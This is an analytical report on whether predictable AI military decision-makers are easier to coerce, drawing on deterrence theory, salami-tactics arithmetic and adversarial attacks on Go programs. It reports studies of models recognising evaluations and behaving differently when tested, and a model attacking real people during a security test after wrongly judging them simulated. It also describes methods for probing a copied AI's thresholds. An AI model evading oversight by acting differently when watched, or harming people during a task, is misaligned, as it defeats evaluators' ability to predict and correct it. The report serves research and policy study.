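# Whether predictable, calculating AI decision-makers are easier to coerce

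## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In international security, coercion means getting someone to do something, or not to do it, by threatening harm. States coerce one another with sanctions, blockades, missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear weapons. Since the Second World War, scholars have developed a large body of theory about when such threats work. Most of it assumes that a human receives the threat and decides how to respond. Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the planning and advice behind such decisions, and some writers expect machines to take over some of the decisions too.

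In this report, a *calculating machine* is an AI decision-maker that picks the option with the best expected outcome at each moment, without anger, pride or fear, by a rule its adversary can predict. Two opposite conclusions seem to follow from this idealisation.

One view is that a predictable, calculating machine is easy to deter. It weighs losses against gains, so anyone who can make it lose more than it gains by attacking can prevent the attack, and need not worry about a leader who lashes out from wounded pride or misjudges the odds in a panic. The other view is that the machine is easy to bully. An adversary who can work out how it weighs losses and gains can ensure that giving way is always the machine's least harmful option. The adversary can take what it wants in steps too small to fight over, or commit itself first in a game of chicken (a contest in which each side wants the other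 to give way and both suffer most if neither does), without fearing a furious reply.

### Who makes each claim

Neither claim has a standard text. The reasoning for easy deterrence is older than AI. As Zatsepina (2025) recounts in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist of international relations, thought nuclear weapons kept the peace partly because "easy calculations of what one country can do to another" lead rational actors to avoid nuclear war. If easy calculations make human leaders cautious, a machine that only calculates should be even more cautious. Zatsepina rejects that extension. She argues that AI adds speed, opacity and algorithmic bias to the decision, and that under present conditions more AI does not mean more stability.

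The argument applies to machines only if an outsider can follow their calculations, which is difficult with present systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) calls them "notoriously opaque" and holds that AI would need substantial advances before it could explain its plans and actions better than people do. The machine must also recognize the threat, because even a calm decision-maker is hard to deter if it misses the warning. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND judged that machines would probably be worse than people at reading the human signals that deterrence involves, especially signals of de-escalation.

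The bullying claim is equally hard to attribute to anyone. Two works on AI as a strategist discuss related questions but don't make the claim. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?*, describes a machine free of fatigue, emotion and the human reluctance to lose what one already holds. He notes that an AI with no concern for prestige might not answer a provocation as a person would, but he does not say that it would be easier to deter or bully. He infers that AI should favour the offence, because people fight hardest to keep what they have and machines need not. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini react to one another's moves in a series of strategy scenarios. He reports behaviour that was far from meek, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. The models constantly probed for advantage and were drawn into spirals of move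 and countermove, even when they were aware of the risk of escalation.

The closest published version of the bullying claim is about agents in general, not armies. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how they came to face the choice. He argues that such agents are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless concern for their reputation is strong enough to stop them.

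The rest of the counter-argument combines ideas from Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose books *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) gave the field much of its vocabulary. Schelling wrote about governments manipulating risk and limiting their own options. His work does not support the view that a machine would be easy to coerce, and one of his thought experiments, about a "little black box" that responds automatically to an enemy's acts, suggests the opposite. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, quotes him as saying that the more automatic the box is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions".

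### Deterrence, compellence, credibility and assurance

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from acting. For example, a government announces that it will sink any ship that lays mines in its harbour. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone act, give something up or back down, as when the same government tells a neighbour that it will destroy the bridges supplying the neighbour's troops in a border town unless they leave by Friday. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, separates the two by their relation to the status quo, which deterrence upholds and compellence seeks to change. She adds that deterrence has failed once the shooting starts, whereas a compellent strategy can include limited force.

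A state can bully another through either compellence or deterrence. Demanding an islet is compellence, while seizing it overnight and then threatening war over any attempt to retake it is, strictly speaking, deterrence.

Credibility is how likely the target of a threat thinks the threatener is to carry it out if the target refuses to comply. A threat of nuclear war over fishing rights has very little credibility, because carrying it out would ruin the threatener over a minor dispute. Assurance is the target's confidence that it will escape punishment if it complies. A family has little reason to pay a ransom if it expects the kidnapper to kill the hostage anyway.

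People tend to forget assurance, the promise to hold fire if the adversary complies, because it looks like the opposite of a threat. Lonergan, following Schelling, counts it among the requirements of deterrence, alongside clear communication, credibility and knowledge of what the adversary values. She adds that automation can strengthen one requirement at the expense of another. A strike system that acts without human approval may make punishment for defiance more believable, but if nobody can easily call it back, it also makes the promise to hold fire less believable.

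### When a threat works

A short inequality ties these ideas together. Let c be the cost of complying, meaning the value of whatever the threatened side must give up or forgo. Let L be the harm threatened, p the chance of suffering that harm after defiance, and q the chance of suffering it after compliance. A side that defies expects to lose pL. A side that complies loses c for certain and still expects to lose qL. Complying is the better choice when c + qL is smaller than pL, or, after rearranging, when

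L(p − q) > c.

Credibility is represented by p, the chance of punishment after defiance, and assurance is high when q, the chance of punishment after compliance, is low. Suppose complying means a loss of 10, the threatened harm is 100, and p is 0.3. If q is 0.05, complying reduces the expected harm by 100 × (0.3 − 0.05) = 25. This exceeds the loss of 10, so the threatened side complies. If q rises to 0.25, the reduction is only 5 and the threatened side defies, even though the threat is just as large and as believable as before. The tipping point is q = 0.2. If p equals q, no threat works, whatever its size, because complying does not lower the chance of punishment.

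The inequality has no term for who started the quarrel, who owns the harbour or whether the demand is outrageous. A person might refuse on any of those grounds. Kokotajlo's consequentialist cannot, by definition, and neither can a calculating machine unless its designers have built such considerations into its costs. With the numbers above and q at 0.05, a machine without them will abandon an attack worth 10 to it and hand over a harbour worth 10 to it on the same terms. The two opening claims are hard to separate because a defender's warning and an extortionist's demand affect the machine through the same calculation.

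An adversary that knows how the machine estimates L, p and q can also compute the largest demand the machine will meet, which here is just under 25. An adversary without that knowledge has to guess, and if it guesses too high, the machine will refuse and the adversary must either fight or back down. Being able to predict the machine also lets the adversary work out how weak a threat can be and still succeed. With perfect assurance (q = 0) and the same threatened harm, a demand of 1 succeeds as soon as the machine estimates the chance of punishment at more than one in a hundred. Salami tactics, which take a large prize in slices too small to be worth fighting over, draw on similar arithmetic.

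Much depends on what c includes. Suppose that giving up something worth 10 today would lead the adversary to demand, and get, another 20 later. Then c is 30, which exceeds the 25 on the other side of the comparison, so the same machine refuses, though it is just as calm and open to inspection. Kokotajlo agrees that in ordinary cases even a consequentialist would refuse to give a school bully its lunch money if paying would invite much more bullying. He doubts that reputation will be enough reason to refuse when the stakes are very high or few others are watching.

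Coercing a machine depends on what can count as harm to it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents sway one another, defines coercion as making a target change its behaviour to avoid or minimise harm. AI agents may not experience suffering, but they depend on tools, task objectives and performance measures, and an adversary can interfere with all of these. A machine deciding on behalf of a state would presumably give most weight to harm done to that state, with the exact weights set by its designers. The argument does not apply to an AI that has escaped human control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that such a system might not weigh harms in a way that deterrence could influence, in which case it would be as hard to coerce as to deter.

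### Four properties in one phrase

Describing the machine as a transparent, dispassionate calculator conflates four properties: being predictable, lacking emotion, deciding afresh at each moment, and tending to give in. A machine can have some of these without the others.

A decision-maker is foreseeable when its adversary can tell in advance what it will do. The adversary may foresee that it will not give in to threats. A marked minefield, for example, is highly foreseeable, but nobody tries to intimidate it. Foresight can also be partial. Wavell Room's *Artificial Intelligence: The Ultimate Deterrence* (2022), an essay by the British Army officer James McEvoy, imagines an adversary that does not know the threshold of provocation above which an AI responds with force, but does know that the AI will strike without question past that threshold. McEvoy expects this combination to make adversaries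 very careful.

A machine without emotion lacks fear as well as anger and pride, and McEvoy's whole case rests on the lack of fear. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as he tells it, both sides gambled that the other would back down, and a Soviet naval officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped the captain of his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo at an American ship. A machine in Arkhipov's place would probably have checked only whether the conditions for firing had been met. McEvoy finds this alarming, but he also thinks it is why a machine without human supervision would make the most effective deterrent. His machine never backs down, although it is as dispassionate as the one in the bullying argument.

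Choosing afresh means that at every step the machine picks whatever is best from then on, even if it had planned something else. This causes the most trouble after a nuclear attack. Hitting back cannot restore the lost cities, so a decision-maker that considers only the consequences still open to it may have no reason to hit back, and an attacker who knows this has less to fear. Johnson, drawing on work by McDermott and colleagues, suggests that in people the desire for revenge supplies the motive, and leaders readily commit themselves to retaliation that looks pointless on an economic model. A response rule, which is a plan fixed in advance for what the machine will do after each possible act by the adversary, can produce the same retaliation without any feeling. Schelling's black box is a device of this sort. Such firmness has its own dangers. In a 2018 article, Payne warns of an AI that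 escalates to meet preset criteria of reputation and credibility and cannot reconsider in time.

Finally, a machine's inclination to yield depends on its values. Suppose two machines that reason identically face the threat from the worked example, worth 25. One values the disputed islet at 10 and gives it up, while the other values it at 40 and fights, though they are equally calm and equally easy to read. Designers who place an enormous weight on avoiding casualties will get a machine that concedes a great deal, and they may not think they have made it weak. A similar weighting may explain one result in the nuclear crises that Payne (2026) simulated between language models in *AI Arms and Influence*. Rivals of the reliably restrained GPT-5.2 learned that they could safely escalate as long as the game had no deadline.

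The bullying argument relies on all four properties, but it leaves unclear which of them gives the adversary leverage. We can find out by removing them one at a time.

### What AI does in armed forces now

No government is known to have let a machine decide whether to fight or give way. Lonergan sorts the present and near-term military uses of AI into intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. Decision support mostly means offering insights, modelling scenarios and recommending courses of action, though she notes that commanders could also delegate decisions to AI agents outright. The great majority of military applications are in more mundane support roles such as logistics and medicine, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

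The same article describes the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, in which every party used AI. American and Israeli forces used it to track their own units and potential targets and to sort the targets for attack. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran used AI to help aim drones and missiles. Nothing has linked AI to the decision to go to war.

Governments have been most explicit about nuclear weapons. In the United States, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in late 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch. China's practice seems to match. A study cited by AI Frontiers looked at more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military and found none for nuclear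 decisions. Johnson wrote in 2023 of a consensus among nuclear-armed powers against automating retaliation. He also mentions a possible exception, Perimetr, a Soviet-era system for automatic nuclear retaliation that Russia still has and that, according to some media accounts, now uses AI.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, concludes that no senior leader is likely to cede all decisions in a crisis to an algorithm. The study draws on two crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023 for 29 players, who each had at least ten years in national security.

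A calculating machine that alone decides how a state responds to a threat is therefore hypothetical, but a weaker version of the case is closer to reality. Mazarr thinks leaders may be too arrogant, and too unsure of the results, ever to hand strategy over to AI completely, but he already sees evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people let a model judge tiring and uncertain problems for them. If a leader habitually follows a model's advice, an adversary that can predict the advice can predict much of the decision.

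## How an adversary could learn what a machine will do

An adversary can try to find out how a machine will respond to a threat by reading what its owner publishes, by provoking it and watching how it reacts, or by running a copy of it through simulated crises. Governments have long studied one another's doctrine and tested one another's reactions, but they have never been able to run a copy of a foreign leader.

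### Doctrine and provocation

Governments that want to deter attacks publish some of their intentions, but they tend to leave the details vague. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member commits only to taking "such action as it deems necessary". An adversary can tell roughly what would provoke NATO, but not whether the response would be sanctions or air strikes. The owner of a machine could publish an equally vague policy, but the machine would still have to choose one response to an attack, so its software and instructions would contain a more exact answer than the published policy.

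An adversary can fill some of the gaps in its knowledge by provoking the machine. Suppose provocations run from 0 (a rude broadcast) to 100 (an invasion), and the machine responds with force at 62, which the adversary does not know. A wrong guess could start a war, so the adversary starts low and works up in steps of 5. The first twelve provocations draw no forceful response. The thirteenth, at 65, does, so the adversary now knows the threshold is between 60 and 65, but it is also in a fight. If it stops sooner, it learns only that the threshold is higher than its last provocation. The machine's owner also sees each incident and can change the threshold before the next one.

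### Running a copy

An adversary with a copy of the machine can start in the middle of the range, by simulating a crisis with a provocation of 50 out of 100. If the copy ignores that, the adversary tries 75, and if the copy responds with force, it tries 25. Each run halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so ten runs narrow it from 100 points to about a tenth of a point. The copy may go to war in half of those runs, but nobody gets hurt and the machine's owner may never find out.

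An adversary that can run an AI model can test its response to a crisis, then change one detail, such as the number of ships, and run it again a thousand times. The model's behaviour depends largely on its *weights*, the numbers it acquires in training. If the weights stay the same and the model keeps no memory between runs, every run starts from the same state. Nobody can test a human leader this way. Intelligence services write profiles of foreign leaders, and officials play them in wargames, but an official may not decide as the leader would. Leaders also remember, so a prime minister who has fallen for one bluff may respond differently to the next.

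An adversary could steal the machine's weights or study a closely related model instead. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. Its survey includes command tools such as Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from the Chinese military. If an AI military adviser is built on a model that anyone can download or rent, an adversary can at least study that underlying model.

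Running a model can also reveal behaviour that questioning it does not. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the model in simulated replications. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Anyone who had predicted its behaviour from its answers would have been wrong, and running the simulations would have corrected the prediction. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

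### Searching a Go program for weaknesses

The clearest demonstration of what an adversary can do with a copy of a machine comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program, or *adversarial policy*, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker could not see KataGo's weights, but it could check how KataGo would respond to any position and use those responses to plan ahead.

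Their first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 95.7% of games. Even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games against the version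 without the added rule. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker played Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. Yet through most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing attacker soon won almost no games. After more training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games against it when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

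*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested more thorough defences. KataGo had trained on many more ring positions, but a new attacker beat its strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games at 512 positions per move, using a different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. A ring attack beat a network from May 2024 in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also trained a program over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. Ring attacks also worked against a program built on a vision transformer, another kind of neural network.

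Tseng and colleagues think that a robust Go program may be possible but would probably need significant changes in design. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat. Their defences made attacks take more effort and succeed less reliably against a program that searched deeply, so a patch can delay attackers even when it does not remove the weakness.

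### From the board to a crisis

An attacker has advantages in Go that it would lack in a crisis. Both players see the whole board, the rules define every legal move, and the attacker can see from the final score whether its trick worked. In a confrontation at sea, the adversary does not know which radar tracks and intelligence reports have reached the machine, so it has to invent them for its copy of the machine. It also has to decide what counts as a realistic crisis. It may get only one attempt against the real machine, which the owner may have changed since the copy was made.

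KataGo lost because it miscalculated. Wang and colleagues note that in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player at a Nash equilibrium (where each side's strategy is a best response to the other's) cannot be exploited. Even an opponent who knew a perfect Go program's entire strategy would find it no easier to beat. In a crisis, however, both sides can lose, and the bullying argument can apply even to a machine that makes no mistakes. KataGo's defeats are evidence of how easily an adversary can find a fixed machine's errors, but they don't show whether calculating correctly is itself a weakness.

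### What a copy leaves out

A language model's output depends on its weights and on all the text it is given. In a military system, that text could include standing instructions from the owner, classified reports and the record of earlier exchanges. An adversary with a perfect copy of the weights might have none of this text.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, August 2026) gives an idea of how much a small difference in the text can matter. Touchent had nine models advise a fictional country, Alpha, in a contest with its neighbour Beta over a resource called oranium. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds, in which tension rose, were fixed in advance. The model chose Alpha's move in the tenth and last round, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). Launching destroyed Beta and won the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompt did not mention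 civilians or morality. Touchent ran the experiment in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each model in each of three situations: Alpha losing badly, the two sides level, and Alpha far ahead.

When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was far ahead and a launch was unnecessary, the rates were 40% and 0%. When Alpha was losing, the language made little difference, and Sonnet launched in 97% of English runs and 90% of Japanese ones. The launch rate of Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 changed with the language only when Alpha was far ahead, from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese.

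In a follow-up test with Sonnet, again with Alpha far ahead, Touchent added an instruction telling the model to do all its thinking in English. The launch rate rose from 40% to 93%, even though the prompt was already in English. When the instruction named Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. An adversary could have the right model and the right crisis and still predict badly because it lacked one sentence of the owner's instructions.

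Language, however, barely affected five of the nine models. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and situation, and Gemini Flash 3 in at least 68%. Touchent had designed the game so that launching was always the best move. The models that most consistently made the calculated choice were therefore also the easiest to predict, and wording mattered most to models that hesitated. The launch rates are a poor guide to what a real nuclear adviser would recommend, because Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, which some models would not otherwise discuss, and set the reasoning models to low effort.

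Random sampling also makes a language model's advice harder for an adversary to predict. A model usually picks each word at random, giving more weight to likelier words, so the same prompt can produce different advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president, in their own words, during a fictional confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared every pair, and repeated this 20 times for each model. They scored the difference between answers from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37, and they treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed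 in substance. All five models gave answers that differed in substance. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

Even with random sampling turned off, a model can be hard for an adversary to predict. When Shrivastava and colleagues turned it off and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the rewording could cause more inconsistency than random sampling had, for most of the models. But their score compares whole plans, so it can count differences that don't matter to an adversary who cares only whether the machine will fight. Two plans that send different diplomats to different meetings, for example, may be equally peaceful. Touchent's launch rates, which come from newer models, measure the choice to fight more directly. They suggest that sensitivity to wording persists in some models and is slight in others.

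Finally, what an adversary has learned may go out of date if the owner updates the machine. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on a late version of KataGo worked poorly against a much earlier one, and vice versa, so a weakness can be specific to one version. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models advising commanders may drift after deployment in ways their operators cannot detect, which would make even the owner's forecasts out of date. But an armed force that has spent months testing a system has a reason not to change it afterwards, and an unchanged system is easier to study.

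### Machines that suspect a test

An adversary could present a model with an imagined crisis to see how it responds, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

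An adversary needs *evaluation invariance*, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, defines as the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. An invariant model could suspect a test every time and still be easy to forecast, because it would not act on the suspicion. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no indication of which way the choices moved or how far, and an adversary would need to know both.

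Other measurements show how hard it would be for an adversary to correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes giving two Claude models a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. Adding one line that told the model the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but an adversary who had learned from Fable 5.1 that suspicion hardly matters would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

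*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were on their best behaviour there. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. If that holds for crises too, a copy of a model in an imagined crisis might hold back or fight depending on whether it thinks it is being tested for restraint or resolve. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Gonzales, 2026) reports OpenAI's own acknowledgement that models' ability to detect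 tests grows with each generation and makes their conduct outside the laboratory harder to measure.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes a forecast less reliable only if that suspicion differs between the simulated crisis and the real one, and a model can mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, as it had in the original incident. An AI military adviser that suspected every crisis was a test might behave much the same in real and simulated ones. None of these studies involved threats between states, so the size of the effect in a crisis is unknown.

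### How much an adversary needs to know

An adversary may know a machine's average response, its response in one given case, or the reasons for its responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's 30 English runs with Alpha far ahead, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be 18 points higher or lower. Running 10,000 would narrow that margin to about one point, but the adversary still could not predict whether the next run would end in a launch. To predict a single case, it needs to know the exact text and the outcome of the random draw, unless the machine's launch rate is close to 0% or 100%.

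An adversary who knows the reasons for a machine's choice knows which features of a situation drive it, and so can forecast what the machine will do in situations nobody has tried. Touchent found a hint of such a reason. Sonnet launched in 1 of 13 runs when its English reasoning in that situation used moral vocabulary, and in 11 of 17 runs when it did not. The model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so the moral words may not have caused the restraint.

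Attacks on Go programs show that understanding a weakness can help an adversary exploit it in more than one machine. Wang and colleagues' ring attacker was fitted to one program, and without further training it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, grasped the idea and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time with no computer help. The expert also used the idea to beat Leela Zero.

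An adversary using salami tactics can rely on a machine's average behavior, because each step risks little and the adversary can stop if the machine responds more firmly. But the average chance of a violent reply must be very low, because the risk accumulates. If each step carries an independent 2% chance of war, twenty steps carry a 33% chance.

An adversary that commits first in a game of chicken is making a single large bet. Suppose it gains 10 if the machine gives way and loses 100 if neither side does. Its expected gain is positive only if the machine gives way more than 100 times in 110, or about 91% of the time. Committing is therefore a bad bet if the adversary knows the machine gives way 80% of the time, however precise that figure is, but a good one at 97%, provided the real crisis resembles the imagined ones. In an unfamiliar crisis, the adversary would have to understand why the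 machine gives way. In Payne's simulated crises, language models had to forecast one another's moves as the game went on.

To stop fearing an irrational reply, an adversary has to rule out rare events, and the machine's average behavior is little help with that. If a copy of the machine never responds irrationally in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without an irrational response. An adversary with a copy could run that many tests for any crisis it can think of, but for other crises it would need to understand why the machine acts as it does. That understanding can also be reassuring if both sides have it.

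## Small steps below the machine's threshold

An adversary that knows roughly where a machine's threshold lies can still take a great deal through repeated small steps that each stay below it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrates the tactic with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts both feet in, then stands up, which gets no more of the child wet, and then wades about without going deeper. Before long the parent is shouting not to swim out of sight. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the term to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader. In the late 1940s, Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their own party after another, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

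The tactic works on governments because they cannot spell out their commitments in full. No state goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray across its border, so every commitment has a threshold below which it does not apply, and often nobody knows exactly where it is. Schelling describes how an adversary looks for this threshold. The adversary stops a convoy or sends an aircraft over the border, and if anyone objects, it calls the incident a mistake. If nobody objects, it repeats the act on a larger scale and treats the first occasion as a precedent.

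### Twenty slices of five

Suppose an adversary wants a territory worth 100 to its defender, a calculating machine. If the machine fights, it loses 30 but always keeps the land under attack. It would fight an attempt to seize the whole territory, because it would lose 30 to save 100. So the adversary takes a slice worth 5, a twentieth of the territory. Fighting would now mean losing 30 to save 5, so the machine gives up the slice. It makes the same comparison for each later slice, and after twenty it has lost all 100, even though it calculated correctly every time.

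The adversary takes a slice of territory without demanding anything, and the machine must then decide whether to start a fight to get it back. Maass quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, two scholars of crisis bargaining, on this reversal: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". The adversary now only has to deter the machine from retaking a small place. The machine is easy to deter, and so loses the territory, because it calmly weighs losses against gains, as the optimists say it does.

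### Looking ahead from the last slice

A machine that considered future slices as well as the current one would predict the loss of 100 and accept a loss of 30 to prevent it. Whether one fight can prevent it depends on what the adversary expects the machine to do next time.

Suppose both sides know that the twentieth slice is the last. When the adversary takes it, the machine would lose 30 by fighting and save only 5. It has no later slices to protect, so it yields. Fighting over the nineteenth slice would be worthwhile only if it deterred the adversary from taking the twentieth. But the adversary can work out in advance that the machine will yield the twentieth whatever happens before, so the machine yields the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth slice, and so on back to the first. The machine can foresee that it will lose all twenty slices, worth 100 in total, but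 it still gives up each one, whereas fighting for them all would mean losing 600.

Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox, which the German economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes the game. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, and one town at a time, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town. If the competitor opens, the chain can share the market and earn 2, or start a price war and earn nothing. Everyone knows the payoffs and sees every earlier decision. In the last town the chain will share, because it has no later competitor to deter. A price war in the town before that would therefore deter no one, so the chain will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 competitors open shops, and the chain earns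 40.

A chain that ignored this reasoning might do better. Trockel imagines one that fights the first seven competitors. The eighth must decide whether to trust the proof that a rational chain never fights or the record of seven price wars. If that competitor and the next eight stay out, the chain has earned 45 with four towns left.

Selten thought deterrence plausible despite his own result, and later economists showed that even slight doubt about what kind of chain they face can keep most competitors out. Trockel describes Selten's version, in which competitors have no such doubt, as a perhaps unrealistic limiting case. It probably is unrealistic for a shopkeeper guessing at a company's motives. But an adversary that has run a copy of the machine through the last slice a thousand times is much closer to having no doubt, so it has little reason to be deterred by a fight over the first slice.

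### When foresight does help

The reasoning back from the last slice needs both sides to know which slice is last. Suppose instead that nobody knows, because the adversary might lose interest after any slice or might go on to the next island. Let d be the chance that another attempt follows each one the machine lets pass. If it always yields, the machine expects to lose

5 + 5d + 5d² + … = 5/(1 − d).

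Suppose also that one fight, at a cost of 30, saves the current slice and ends the attempts for good. Then fighting is the better choice when

5/(1 − d) > 30, that is, when d > 5/6.

At d = 0.8, the machine can expect five attempts in all and a loss of 25 from yielding, so it yields. At d = 0.9, it can expect ten attempts and a loss of 50, so it fights. An adversary that can predict the fight will not take the first slice, so the machine's predictability lets it keep the territory without a fight.

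This result depends heavily on the assumption that one fight ends the attempts. If the adversary gives up after a fight only half the time, and the machine has to fight again whenever the adversary returns, fighting is worthwhile only if d exceeds 10/11. If fights never discourage the adversary, fighting is not worthwhile at any value of d, because the machine loses 30 each time to avoid losing 5. Even in an open-ended contest, the adversary may not take one fight as a sign of more to come. If it is convinced that the machine will go back to yielding, the machine gains too little by fighting and does go back to yielding, as the adversary expected.

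Maass reaches a similar condition with a model of two rival states. After one of them makes a seizure, the other can retaliate at a cost r, with a probability v of undoing it. It accepts the seizure when

r > v(i + x),

where i is the influence it has just lost and x is what it expects to lose later if it lets the seizure stand. With r = 30, i = 5 and retaliation that always works, the defender fights only if it expects to lose more than another 25, which again means a d above 5/6. If retaliation has only an even chance of working, i and x together must exceed 60, and d must exceed 11/12. An adversary can therefore protect a seizure by making it hard to undo as well as by keeping it small.

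It can also influence the defender's estimate of x by presenting each slice as the last. In 1819 the United States renounced any claim to Texas in the treaty that gave it Florida. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated the treaty, instructed the American minister to Mexico to raise the subject of moving the border into Texas. Maass thinks leaders in a rivalry tend to overestimate the other side's ambitions, partly because crises strain them emotionally and partly because they habitually read hostile intent into unwelcome acts. A machine free of that strain might estimate d more accurately, but it would also lack a bias that sometimes protects people from false assurances.

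### How states take territory

Maass defines salami tactics in terms of the *fait accompli*, a gain that one side takes without the other's consent and before the other can respond. The loser must then accept the new situation or try to reverse it. A single fait accompli is not enough to count as salami tactics, because Maass reserves the term for limited seizures within a lasting rivalry, with the prospect of more to follow. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, describes Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a fait accompli that was neither gradual nor coercive.

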